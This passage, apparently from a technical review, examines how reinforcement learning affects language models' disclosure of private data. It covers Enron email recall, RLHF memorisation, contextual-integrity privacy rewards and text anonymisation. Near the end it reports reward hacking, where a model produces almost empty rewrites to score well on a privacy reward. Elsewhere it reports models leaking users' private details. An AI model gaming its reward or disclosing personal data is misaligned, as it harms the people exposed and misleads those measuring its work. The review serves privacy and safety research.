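They also made up 100 people and gave each a decoy address that appears nowhere in the corpus. The models never produced one. Any match would have been a guess miscounted as recall. However, the decoys combined a fragment of the name with a two-digit number, which a model guessing from company conventions would hardly ever write. The result is therefore good evidence against accidental matches with odd strings, but weaker evidence against educated guesses. Zero out of 100 is also compatible with a true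 rate of up to about 3 per cent, not far below Qwen3-8B's 5 per cent after training.

Another control used the requests that named nobody. About 82 per cent of the addresses DeepSeek listed in response were real, both before and after training. The published figures are consistent with 50 real addresses out of 61 before training and 83 out of 101 after it, which would mean that false addresses also rose, from 11 to 18.

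Refusal rates changed little with training. DeepSeek's was identical before and after, so a greater willingness to answer can't easily explain its result. The two Qwen models refused less often, but Qwen3-8B's answer rate rose only from 13.7 to 18.8 per cent, an increase of about 40 per cent, while its recall rose tenfold. Fewer refusals could explain most of the rise in recall only if the newly answered requests were mainly those for which the model had the right address. The paper opens with an example of a model that refuses before training and discloses afterwards, but its measurements suggest that this was not the usual pattern.

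General ability also seemed intact, although the check used only 60 multiple-choice questions, too few to detect a modest decline. A developer who monitored only refusals and general ability would probably have missed the change in DeepSeek.

Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model at the checkpoint where its recall was highest, which exaggerates the effect. They tested every 15 training steps, so a full run would give about 65 checkpoints. If DeepSeek's true recall had stayed at 0.155, sampling noise would typically have put the highest of 65 readings at most six percentage points above that, but the observed rise was 21.5 points. By a similar calculation, noise does not explain the whole rise in the other two models either, and Qwen3-8B's recall climbed over the course of training instead of peaking once. The increase is probably real but smaller than reported. The evidence is limited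 to one training run per model, one company's emails and one kind of personal data.

### Easier access to stored facts

The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning made the models better at retrieving what their weights already held. The main support comes from an earlier experiment on ordinary facts, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025), which the Enron study's two authors also co-wrote.

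They sorted questions by how often the subject and answer appear together in a large text collection. They trained the model on questions it got wrong whose subject and answer never appeared together. They tested it on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together but which it still got wrong in repeated attempts. The facts needed for the test questions were probably in the weights but hard to get out. The two sets also covered different kinds of relation, so the training questions could not directly teach the model the test answers.

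Qwen3-8B answered 10.1 per cent of the test questions correctly after reinforcement learning, and 0.96 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions. Some improvement from zero was likely even without training, because a model that gets a fact right one time in five will fail three attempts in a row about half the time. The low score after supervised fine-tuning suggests that this effect was small.

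The same experiment compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B:

| Training method | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Imitating the supplied answers | 0.96% |
| Imitating the model's own correct answers, sampled once at the start | 2.40% |
| Imitating the model's own correct answers, resampled throughout | 9.62% |
| GRPO on answers sampled once at the start | 3.37% |
| GRPO on answers resampled once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
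| GRPO on answers resampled before every update | 10.1% |

Most of the gain came from repeatedly sampling the model's current answers and reinforcing the correct ones. GRPO also makes below-average answers less likely, but this added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues also compared the internal activity of base models and reasoning models, and found that they represented statements of fact similarly but questions differently. We would expect this if training had changed how the models search for facts but not the facts they store.

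They describe that search as stepping through related knowledge, for example from a chapter of medical codes to a range and then to a single code. An email address belongs to no such hierarchy, so it is less clear what the steps would be. DeepSeek-V3.1 also ran in non-thinking mode in the Enron study, so it did not reason separately before answering. Easier access is a plausible explanation for the Enron result, but the stepwise search remains untested there. Zhang and Mireshghallah also report no run with supervised fine-tuning or a random reward, either of which would show whether the correctness reward was responsible.

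The result fits poorly with the simpler explanation that training only made likely answers likelier. If an address has a 3 per cent chance of appearing in each answer, raising its odds to the power of 1.2, as in the earlier example of narrowing, would cut that chance to about 1.5 per cent. Narrowing raises the chances of addresses that were already the most likely answer and lowers the chances of the rest, so it should not greatly increase the number of addresses that appear at least once in many attempts.

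### From a correctness rule to a learned reward model

The reward in the Enron study was a rule, so the study does not directly show a reward model failing to penalise a leak. No training question asked for an address, so the rule never had a leaked one to score. Subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that leaked would therefore have left this training run unchanged, even with a perfect privacy detector, just as the penalty had no effect on comparisons in which neither answer leaked. To discourage disclosure, the developer would also have to include prompts on which the policy sometimes discloses.

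A KL penalty has a similar limitation because it measures how far the policy has moved on the training prompts, which here were factual questions. It might slow changes in how the model retrieves facts, but it does not directly restrain how the model answers requests for an address.

The same mechanism could operate with a learned reward model. RLHF also samples fresh answers from the current policy, and a reward model that favours accurate, complete answers would reinforce successful recall. Evidence from ordinary facts suggests that training on a fixed set of comparisons, as standard DPO does, would have a weaker effect. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on memorised personal data.

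Using a learned reward model instead of the rule could also shift the result in either direction. A reward model usually can't check an obscure fact, so it may score a confident invention as highly as a correct answer. The policy might then produce more false addresses, and precision would fall below 82 per cent. If the comparisons used to train the reward model included refusals to give out contact details, the policy might also learn to decline.

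The correctness rule had no such preference for declining. A refusal earned 0.1, the same as a wrong answer, while a correct answer earned 1. If an attempt has probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$0.1 + 0.9q$$

which is better than refusing whenever $q$ is above zero. Raising the reward for declining to 0.4 would make an attempt worthwhile only when $q$ exceeds one third. That would discourage wild guesses but would do little for privacy, since it spares exactly the answers that the model is most likely to get right, including addresses it has memorised well.

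### Following data through the stages of RLHF

Pappu and colleagues worried instead about the comparisons that companies collect from users. The users' code may contain private information, which the trained model might later repeat to somebody else. Their main experiments used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, and a reward model with 220 million.

To know exactly what the model had been trained on, the researchers generated 6,554 Python examples that call a fictitious software library. In 1,489 of these, they replaced a file path with one of 100 invented paths containing a person's name, as a stand-in for personal data. They used another set of about 3,500 examples to test whether the model would reproduce a whole line of ordinary code.

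A code model can write the right line simply because it is good at code. Pappu and colleagues therefore compared each model with a control model that had not trained on the examples. Let $e(f,x)$ be the edit distance between model $f$'s output and the true continuation of example $x$, meaning the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer. They count $x$ as memorised if

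$$e(f_{\text{trained}}, x) \le 0.1 \quad \text{and} \quad e(f_{\text{control}}, x) > 0.1$$

They also left out examples whose prompt already contained something close to the answer.

In their first experiment, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the examples, and it memorised 319 of the ordinary lines. They then ran reinforcement learning with a reward model that had not been trained on this data. Between 43 and 47 per cent of the 319 lines remained memorised, depending on the KL penalty. They write in the abstract that a majority survive, which is inconsistent with these figures.

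The strength of the KL penalty mattered far more for the file paths. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8 per cent of cases. Reinforcement learning left that rate unchanged with a KL coefficient of 0.5, but reduced it to 46.8 per cent with 0.1 and to 12.6 per cent with 0.005. This supports the earlier point that a KL penalty preserves the policy's initial tendency to disclose data. But the model trained with the weakest penalty also got worse at completing single lines of code, with its test score falling from 0.507 to 0.217, so it may have lost the paths along with much of its ability.

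The next experiment put the examples into the reward model's training data instead. The policy saw the prompts during reinforcement learning but never the answers. Pappu and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the answers directly, and with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO:

| How the examples entered training | Ordinary lines memorised | File paths with names reproduced |
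|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward-model data, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model scored examples containing paths with names well above the others, so it had clearly learned to prefer them. But the policy never reproduced any of these paths. A score can only reinforce text that the policy writes, and the policy had almost no chance of writing a particular invented path. IPO, by contrast, directly raises the probability of the preferred text, token by token, relative to the rejected text.

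Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is safer than direct preference learning for sensitive comparisons. The gap in memorisation is large for ordinary code, but the IPO runs used Gemma instead of Gemini Nano, which may explain some of the gap. For the file paths, which were meant to represent personal data, the gap is only 0.6 points, and the paper's abstract does not mention how small it is. The results for IPO may also not transfer to DPO, which uses a different loss.

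Data used only as prompts during reinforcement learning also carried a low risk. The final model had memorised fewer than 0.5 per cent of these prompts after 70 passes through the data. A weaker KL penalty raised the rate, and a learning rate ten times higher nearly doubled it. With Gemini Pro, a larger model, the rate stayed below 1 per cent on every dataset tested, including ordinary conversation.

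The paper suggests that developers may therefore be able to use sensitive data to train reward models. The 2024 version gives data collected from users as an example, but the published version does not. The advice holds only if developers use the data solely to train the reward model. Many developers first fine-tune the policy on the chosen answers from the same comparisons, as Li and colleagues did, and Pappu and colleagues found the most memorised file paths at that stage.

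### Storing a record and making it reachable

A model has stored a record if it would behave differently had the record been missing from its training data. Whether the record is reachable depends on how likely the model is to produce it in answer to a realistic request. A model can store a record for years and almost never produce it. If later training raises the record's chance of appearing from 1 in 10,000 answers to 1 in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 answers rises from 0.5 per cent to 39 per cent, even though the model has learned nothing new about the person.

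This explains most of the apparent conflict. The Enron addresses had probably been in the policy's weights since pretraining, so a better way of answering questions could make them retrievable even though the policy was not writing addresses during training. The file paths in the reward model's data were never in those weights, so better retrieval cannot produce them.

The results still conflict somewhat, because Pappu and colleagues' first experiment did examine old data, and reinforcement learning made stored code and file paths less reachable or left them as they were. For the ordinary lines, this is partly due to the counting method. They followed only the 319 lines that the model already reproduced, so the count could not rise even if other lines became reachable during reinforcement learning. If Zhang and Mireshghallah had followed only the 31 addresses that DeepSeek could already recall,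 they would have missed the increase too.

That does not explain the result for file paths, because Pappu and colleagues measured the rate over the whole set and found no rise. The results may differ because Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded correct recall, while the code experiment rewarded continuations that resembled the preferred ones. If so, the effect of reinforcement learning on old records depends on whether the reward favours recall, and a general-purpose reward model could fall anywhere between these two cases.

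A later study casts doubt on how low the risk for new data is. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that open models readily repeat examples from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, rather than comparing characters. One generated maths question scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to a training example, but only 0.699 for character similarity, below the usual threshold of 0.9. They estimate that matching characters misses at least nine in ten such cases. Two of the researchers, Hayes and Shumailov, also worked on the code study.

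Pappu and colleagues matched characters, so their rates could be too low by this standard. How much that matters for privacy depends on the record. A phone number with one wrong digit is a different number, so character matching is the right test for contact details. However, it would miss a paraphrase of someone's medical history, which exposes them just as the original would. Similarity in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model that has learned what maths questions generally look like may write one close to a training example it never memorised.

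### Memorisation or clues in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, challenge this kind of research from the opposite direction. They argue that many supposed leaks are guesses based on clues in the prompt. Their measure of those clues is the longest run of characters that the prompt $p$ shares with the target $s$, as a fraction of the target's length:

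$$c(s,p) = \frac{\operatorname{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest common substring, after removing punctuation and capitals. For email addresses, they calculate this separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, leaving out endings such as ".com", and take an average weighted by length. Suppose that a prompt contains only the invented name Jan Sample. The address jan.sample@firm.test then scores 10/13, or 0.77, because the name supplies nearly all of it. The address kite42@firm.test scores only 0.2, so a model that produced it would almost certainly have seen it before.

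Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The largest model correctly completed about 1 per cent of email addresses when given the 100 tokens that came before them in the training data. The average overlap was 0.90 for the successes and 0.50 for the failures. Among targets with overlap below 0.5, the success rate was almost zero. The models succeeded far less often when given only a name, and about 80 per cent of the addresses they got right were Gmail addresses, most of them close to the person's name.

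The most convincing evidence that the models were not recalling records comes from addresses they had never seen. At a given level of overlap, the models completed these about as often as addresses from their training data. If they had been recalling records, they should have completed the training addresses more often.

Although the rate was almost zero, the largest model reproduced one Belarusian email address that had no overlap with the prompt and an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. Even rare cases like these matter to the people concerned. When overlap is high, the test can't distinguish guessing from recall. Luo and colleagues have therefore shown that earlier studies overstated the evidence for memorisation, but not that the models memorised little.

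Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the Enron emails. Given only a name, it produced 28 correct addresses, half of them from general email services. This result isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's 74 out of 200, because GPT-J is more than a hundred times smaller and gave only its single most likely answer to each prompt. An address with a 5 per cent chance of appearing would rarely be the most likely answer, but it would appear at least once in ten sampled answers about 40 per cent of the time. They studied models only after pretraining, so their results don't show whether later reinforcement learning makes records easier to extract.

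Zhang and Mireshghallah respond to this criticism by arguing that their requests naming nobody provide no clue to any particular address, so the increase there must be recall. But the models listed a name with each address, and a name the model has just written is as good a clue as one in the prompt. A model that remembered who worked at Enron could construct many real addresses from the company's usual pattern. Zhang and Mireshghallah filtered out such addresses for the 200 named targets, but they checked the open lists against every address in the corpus.

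The named targets are therefore the better evidence, and the available data could make it stronger. For each address that DeepSeek produced only after training, Zhang and Mireshghallah could calculate the overlap with the person's name, leaving out the company domain that every target shares. If most of the addresses had little overlap, the models had almost certainly recalled them. If most had a high overlap, reinforcement learning may have improved the models' guesses instead. A correct guess would still give a stranger a working address, but deleting the record from the training data would not prevent the guess.

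## A reward for sharing only what the task needs

The correctness rule in the Enron experiment had no privacy term, and the training questions gave the policy no address to disclose. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) instead trained assistants on tasks with a user's private details in the prompt, using a rule that adds points for disclosing details the task needs and subtracts points for disclosing the rest. Leaks became less common in all eight models they trained, whereas RLHF on general preferences had raised leakage from the prompt in Li and colleagues' published results.

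### The same fact in two messages

The reward is based on contextual integrity, a theory associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting. Each flow has a sender, a recipient, a person the information is about, a type of information and a transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared, such as confidentiality or consent.

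Suppose a tenant has had knee surgery. Her assistant should mention the surgery in an email to book physiotherapy, but not in one asking her landlord to repair the boiler. A detector therefore has to consider the recipient and purpose of each email. If it always flagged medical information, it would wrongly flag the first email, and if it never did, it would miss the leak when the second mentioned the surgery.

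### Examples with labels

Lan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the training data. They first combined a format (email or chat message), one of ten domains (such as healthcare or work) and one of three principles. Confidentiality rules out information unrelated to the task, proportionality rules out more detail than the task needs, and consent rules out details about a third person who has not agreed to share them. GPT-4 turned each combination into several outlines that listed the types of information the task requires and the types the principle restricts. It then filled in the outlines with invented people, facts and past conversations.

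For each piece of information, GPT-4 also chose a one- or two-word keyword that an answer would be very likely to contain if it used that information. Only the reward function uses the keywords and their labels, "required" or "restricted". The assistant's prompt contains the task and all the information mixed together, under neutral headings that don't reveal the labels. The resulting dataset has 729 examples, with 590 for training, 66 for choosing the best checkpoint and 73 for testing.

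### Scoring an answer

Let $A$ be the set of required keywords and $D$ the set of restricted ones, and let $A_{\text{present}}$ and $D_{\text{present}}$ be those that appear in the answer. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the response violates the required format} \\ \dfrac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \dfrac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the email to the landlord, suppose that the required keywords are "boiler", "4B" and "Tuesday", and the restricted ones are "surgery" and "overdraft". Here are two invented answers:

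- "The boiler in flat 4B has stopped working. I'm at home on Tuesday if you can send someone." This contains all three required keywords and no restricted ones, so it earns $3/3 - 0/2 = 1$.
- "The boiler in flat 4B has stopped working. I'm at home all week after knee surgery." This contains two required keywords and one restricted one, so it earns $2/3 - 1/2 = 0.17$.

A correctly formatted refusal would earn 0, and so would an answer that disclosed everything, because $3/3 - 2/2 = 0$. The policy therefore can't do well by always refusing or always sharing. GRPO compares 16 answers to the same task, so the penalty affects training whenever some of them leak and others don't.

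Dividing by the number of restricted keywords means that the more private information an assistant can see, the smaller the penalty for disclosing any one piece. With three required keywords and five restricted ones, leaking one restricted item lowers the reward by 0.20, while omitting one required item lowers it by 0.33. A complete answer with one leak therefore scores 0.80, more than the 0.67 for an answer with no leaks and one omission. For an assistant with access to a whole mailbox, the penalty for a single leak could be close to zero.

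### Why the model reasons first

The required format is a reasoning section followed by the answer. The prompt tells the model to describe the task and decide, for each piece of information, whether sharing it is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. Lan and colleagues argue that judging what is appropriate to share in a given context is a reasoning problem, so reinforcement learning should make models better at it, as it has with mathematics and coding.

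The reward checks only that the reasoning is present, not what it says. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants to tell their family about a friend's new job. Before training, the model's email mentioned that the friend had disliked the long hours in the old job. After training, the email left this out but included a description of the new employer, although the model had classed both details as "optional". Its stated categories therefore don't explain its choice. Lan and colleagues do not report training a model without the reasoning section, so it is unknown how much that section contributed to the improvement.

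Models trained specifically to reason also did worse. In the doctoral dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, 62.5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers contained every required keyword and no restricted one. The figure was 45.3 per cent for a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Lan and colleagues suggest that this extra training focused on science and code at the expense of everyday situations.

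### Results on the synthetic tasks

The table shows each model before and after reinforcement learning. An answer counts as a leak if it contains any restricted keyword.

| Model | Leaked | Included everything required | Included everything required and leaked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.5% → 40.6% | 35.9% → 43.7% | 4.7% → 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.8% → 42.2% | 53.1% → 51.6% | 12.5% → 28.1% |
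| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.1% → 25.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% → 10.9% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% → 20.3% | 64.3% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4% → 21.9% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

After training, leakage fell by at least 17 percentage points in all six models. Four of them included everything required more often than before, and the other two did so only slightly less often, so the drop did not come from saying less. Three of the six still leaked in at least a quarter of their answers.

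The test is small, and it seems to have been even smaller than the 73 examples Lan and colleagues describe. The percentages for the trained models correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 64. Those for the untrained Mistral and Llama models fit totals of 49 and 42, perhaps because the researchers left out answers in the wrong format. If so, the before and after figures for these two models cover different sets of examples, and Mistral's improvement, the largest in the table, is less certain than it looks.

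With 64 answers, a result of 75 per cent has a sampling error of about 11 percentage points either way. The falls in leakage for the Qwen models are mostly too large to be due to chance, but the test is too small to compare models with similar scores reliably. Lan and colleagues say that larger models score higher, but Qwen2.5-14B got only one more answer fully right than Qwen2.5-7B, and Mistral-7B did better than both.

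### Changing the weight on leaks

Lan and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B with different weights on the two parts of the reward:

$$R = \alpha\,\frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \gamma\,\frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

The last two columns come from PrivacyLens, a separate test on which the same model leaked 44.8 per cent of the time without reinforcement learning.

| $\alpha$, $\gamma$ | Leaked | Included everything required | Leaked on PrivacyLens | Helpfulness on PrivacyLens (0–3) |
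|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.25 | 28.1% | 71.9% | 38.5% | 2.12 |
| 1, 0.5 | 21.9% | 76.6% | 35.7% | 2.02 |
| 1, 1 | 25.0% | 67.2% | 33.7% | 2.08 |
| 0.5, 1 | 20.3% | 71.9% | 34.1% | 1.98 |
| 0.25, 1 | 17.2% | 68.8% | 32.3% | 2.01 |

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so apart from its effect on the format penalty, only the ratio between the two weights matters. That ratio shifts sixteenfold in favour of the penalty from the first row to the last, but leakage on PrivacyLens fell by only about six points. A heavier penalty seems to reduce leaks, but having any penalty mattered more than its exact size.

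The results for completeness are less regular. The default reward, with equal weights, was the worst of the five at including everything required. This could easily be chance, since it trailed the best setting by only six answers out of 64.

### Transfer to messages and tool calls

PrivacyLens (Shao et al., 2024) tests assistants that use tools such as email and notes. The assistant receives a task and a record of earlier steps in which it read private material, and must take the final action, such as sending a message. A language model judges whether the action reveals anything sensitive and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 3. The material is much longer than in the synthetic tasks, and people helped supply the privacy norms.

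Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, a blog post about the research, gives leakage rates for four models, with helpfulness here in brackets:

| Model | Original | With the reasoning prompt | With the prompt and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% (1.78) | 28.8% (1.17) | 31.1% (1.84) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% (1.99) | 44.8% (2.13) | 33.7% (2.08) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% (1.05) | 21.3% (1.29) | 18.5% (1.18) |
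| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% (2.37) | 42.8% (2.27) | 33.9% (2.30) |

The results for the two Qwen models best support Lan and colleagues' account. The prompt reduced leakage in both models, reinforcement learning reduced it further, and helpfulness hardly changed. For Mistral, the prompt alone gave the lowest leakage but made the model much less helpful. Training restored its helpfulness but raised leakage by about two points. Llama showed no net change.

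Llama's low leakage at the start partly reflects poor performance, because an assistant that doesn't complete the task has less opportunity to leak. PrivacyLens therefore also reports leakage among only the actions that score 2 or 3 for helpfulness. By this measure, Llama's leakage fell from 38.9 to 29.4 per cent, and the other three models improved too. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful actions before and after training may come from different tasks.

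Lan and colleagues say in their introduction that they reduced leakage on PrivacyLens by up to 40 per cent. The largest relative fall in the plain leakage rate after reinforcement learning was 36 per cent, for Qwen2.5-14B. The 40 per cent figure matches Mistral's result with the prompt alone.

The transfer still matters because the PrivacyLens judge assesses meaning, not keywords, so leakage should not have fallen if the models had learned only to avoid particular strings. Lan's dissertation reports similar results for Qwen2.5-7B on ConfAIde, another privacy benchmark. When the model summarised meetings, the share of summaries that revealed a secret fell from 80 to 30 per cent, while the share that omitted necessary information rose from 10 to 15 per cent. All the rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which would fit a test of only 20 meetings.

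Prompting can do better than this on stronger models. Microsoft also describes PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes a model list each flow of information and decide whether to allow it. It reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.1 to 8.3 per cent without training. The same post suggests that PrivacyLens understates the risk. With a general privacy instruction, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17.4 per cent of cases that used two tools, and the rate rose to 24.3 per cent when researchers replaced the written records with working tools. With PrivacyChecker, the rate stayed at about 7 per cent.

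### What keywords miss

In the email to the landlord, the tenant's assistant could write that she is "at home on Tuesday, recovering from an operation on her knee". This reveals as much as the word "surgery", but contains no restricted keyword and earns the full reward. Lan and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling GPT-4 to choose keywords that any message conveying the information would have to contain, but their examples show that it did not always do so. In one, a user books a restaurant, and the restricted keyword for a medical note is a long identifier that joins the name of the condition to the name of a doctor, so a message that named only the condition would pass.

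In the same example, the reward would also penalise a good answer. The user asks for a table for a "private event", but GPT-4 made "private" the restricted keyword for one of the past conversations, so an assistant that repeated the user's phrase would lose points. In another example, a student writes to a tutoring centre and must not mention a family problem, for which the keyword is "uncle". If the rule matches any run of letters, calling a topic "unclear" would count as a leak because the word contains "uncle".

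GPT-4's labels are also open to dispute. A diner might well want the restaurant to know about a condition that affects what they can eat, yet GPT-4 labels it as restricted in the example. If the label is wrong, the reward trains the assistant to withhold useful information. Lan and colleagues call their reward "simple and auditable but coarse", and propose a learned reward model or a language-model judge for finer decisions. Such a scorer could recognise a paraphrase, but it would again be unclear whether it had learned to penalise disclosure.

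An answer can also reveal a fact without stating it. A message saying that the tenant can't manage stairs until her stitches come out doesn't mention surgery, but any reader would guess it. A keyword rule can't detect this kind of leak, but a reward computed by a simulated attacker that tries to work out the hidden fact might.

A keyword penalty worked less well in an experiment on a different kind of hidden information. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained one model as both teacher and student. The teacher received hints about how a stronger model had solved a task, and the student had to work without them. The hints were mostly about which tools to use, so they were not personal data. Penalising keywords reduced leakage of the hints, but not substantially.

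The difference may have two causes. First, a hint to look up a customer's number before their order can be worded in many ways, whereas GPT-4 was instructed to pick distinctive keywords for Lan and colleagues' data. Second, the teacher needs the hint to do its task, while an assistant writing to a landlord loses nothing by leaving out the surgery. If the second reason is right, the penalty will work less well when the private fact would help with the task.

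All these methods need someone to decide in advance what is private. That is manageable for 729 invented examples but much harder for real mailboxes, where one message may contain both a meeting time and a diagnosis. The trained assistant needs no labels when people use it, so only whoever prepares the training data has to do the labelling.

### Later tests of the same reward

*It Takes Two* (2026), by researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai, used Lan and colleagues' data and reward on seven models. It compared the reward with a new method, self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model first writes explanations of why each item is allowed or not. Two copies of the model then act as teachers. One sees the reasons for sharing the allowed items, and the other sees the reasons for withholding the rest. Training moves the model's prediction of each word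 towards both teachers by minimising

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{allow}}) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{disallow}})$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. The model gets feedback on every word, whereas Lan and colleagues' reward gives one number for the whole answer and does not identify the words that lost points. Leakage on PrivacyLens was as follows:

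| Model | Before training | Lan and colleagues' reward | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.9% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 25.8% | 28.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56.6% | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.9% | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 27.4% | 25.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0% | 37.9% | 32.5% |

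The reward reduced leakage in six of the seven models, by an average of about four points across all seven. In Lan and colleagues' own results, leakage fell by an average of 13 points from the original models, but much of that came from the reasoning prompt, and reinforcement learning reduced leakage by only about a further five points. If the models in *It Takes Two* already had that prompt before training, the two sets of results roughly agree.

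Self-distillation leaked least in six of the seven models, though sometimes by a tiny margin. The comparison may also understate how well the reward can work, because *It Takes Two* used the same learning rate as Lan and colleagues but trained with LoRA, a technique that trains only small additions to a model's weights. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training.

The gap between the methods was wider on CIMemories, a test in which an assistant stores more and more information about its user while doing a series of tasks. After 48 tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had leaked about 26 per cent of the protected details at least once in five attempts. Training with the reward lowered this to about 21 per cent, and self-distillation lowered it to less than 5 per cent. Large commercial models also leak. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes research in which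 GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40, and to 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompt five times.

Self-distillation still depends on Lan and colleagues' labels, and *It Takes Two* checked only final answers, not the reasoning before them or what the assistant writes to its memory. Both methods also train the assistant to write to a recipient who doesn't press for more information. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies negotiations in which the other side has opposing interests and keeps probing for information to use against the user. It argues that norms about what is appropriate to share in a given context do not cover that threat.

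## Rewards for removing identifying details from text

A simulated attacker might detect the implied facts that Lan and colleagues' keyword reward missed. Several groups have based rewards on such an attacker, but for a narrower task than an assistant's. The task is to rewrite a text so that readers can't infer its author's personal attributes.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small language model with a reward for removing identifying details from text. They also describe how the model exploited weaker versions of that reward, which makes their work a useful case of reward hacking. Their published figures support some parts of that account much better than others.

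### The task and the simulated attacker

One comment in their paper reads "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days". It contains no name, number or address, and a commercial tool for detecting personal data left it unchanged. A language model can still infer that the commenter has a low income. The aim is to rewrite such comments so that the inference fails but the text stays readable and keeps its meaning.

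The comments come from SynthPAI, a dataset of invented people and texts written in their voices. Its labels cover eight attributes: age, education, gender, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested on 723 comments by people whose texts the model had not seen in training, and on 500 harder texts in which the clues are spread through a story. The attacker in these tests was GLM-5, a much stronger model than the one they trained. It correctly inferred 62.0 per cent of attributes from the unedited comments and 78.1 per cent from the harder texts.

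GRASP builds on SEAL, the DPO-based method in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025). Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o guess an author's attributes, rewrite the text to block those guesses, and repeat this up to three times. They then used supervised fine-tuning on the records to train a small model to rewrite texts, guess attributes and judge the quality of rewrites. For the DPO stage, they paired different versions of the same text and preferred the one that exposed fewer attributes, or exposed them less clearly, and was at least as useful. GPT-4o wrote all the versions, so DPO gave no direct signal about rewrites that only the small model would produce.

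Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh kept the fine-tuning and replaced DPO with GRPO. Their policy, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, generated eight rewrites for each of 5,000 training prompts. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model served as both attacker and quality judge, and a KL penalty kept the policy close to that copy. After training, the model rewrites a text over several rounds and predicts in each round which attributes are still exposed.

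### How the reward works

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the attributes to hide, and $\mathcal{P}'$ those for which the attacker still makes a confident guess after reading the rewrite $x'$. The guess counts whether it is right or wrong. Let $\bar{c}$ be the attacker's average confidence in those guesses, or zero if it makes none. The privacy part of the reward is

$$r_p(x') = 0.7\left(1 - \frac{|\mathcal{P}'|}{|\mathcal{P}|}\right) + 0.3\,(1 - \bar{c})$$

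The utility part, $r_u$, is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented content. The full reward is

$$R(x') = \begin{cases} 0.9\,r_p(x') + 0.1\,r_u(x') & \text{if } r_u(x') \ge 0.55 \text{ and the length is acceptable} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rewrite's length is acceptable if it is between half and twice the original's word count. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that without this limit, the policy learned to produce almost empty rewrites, which leak nothing and score well on privacy.

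Here are three possible rewrites of the comment about rent, with invented scores and income as the only attribute to hide:

| Rewrite | Attacker's confidence | $r_u$ | Reward | Reward without the confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.127 | 0.10 |
| Softened | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Clue removed | no guess | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The confidence term rewards partial progress, so the softened comment scores higher than the original. If the reward counted only exposed attributes, the softened comment would score lower, because it loses a little utility and would gain no reward for privacy.

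### Without the confidence term, the model stops hiding anything

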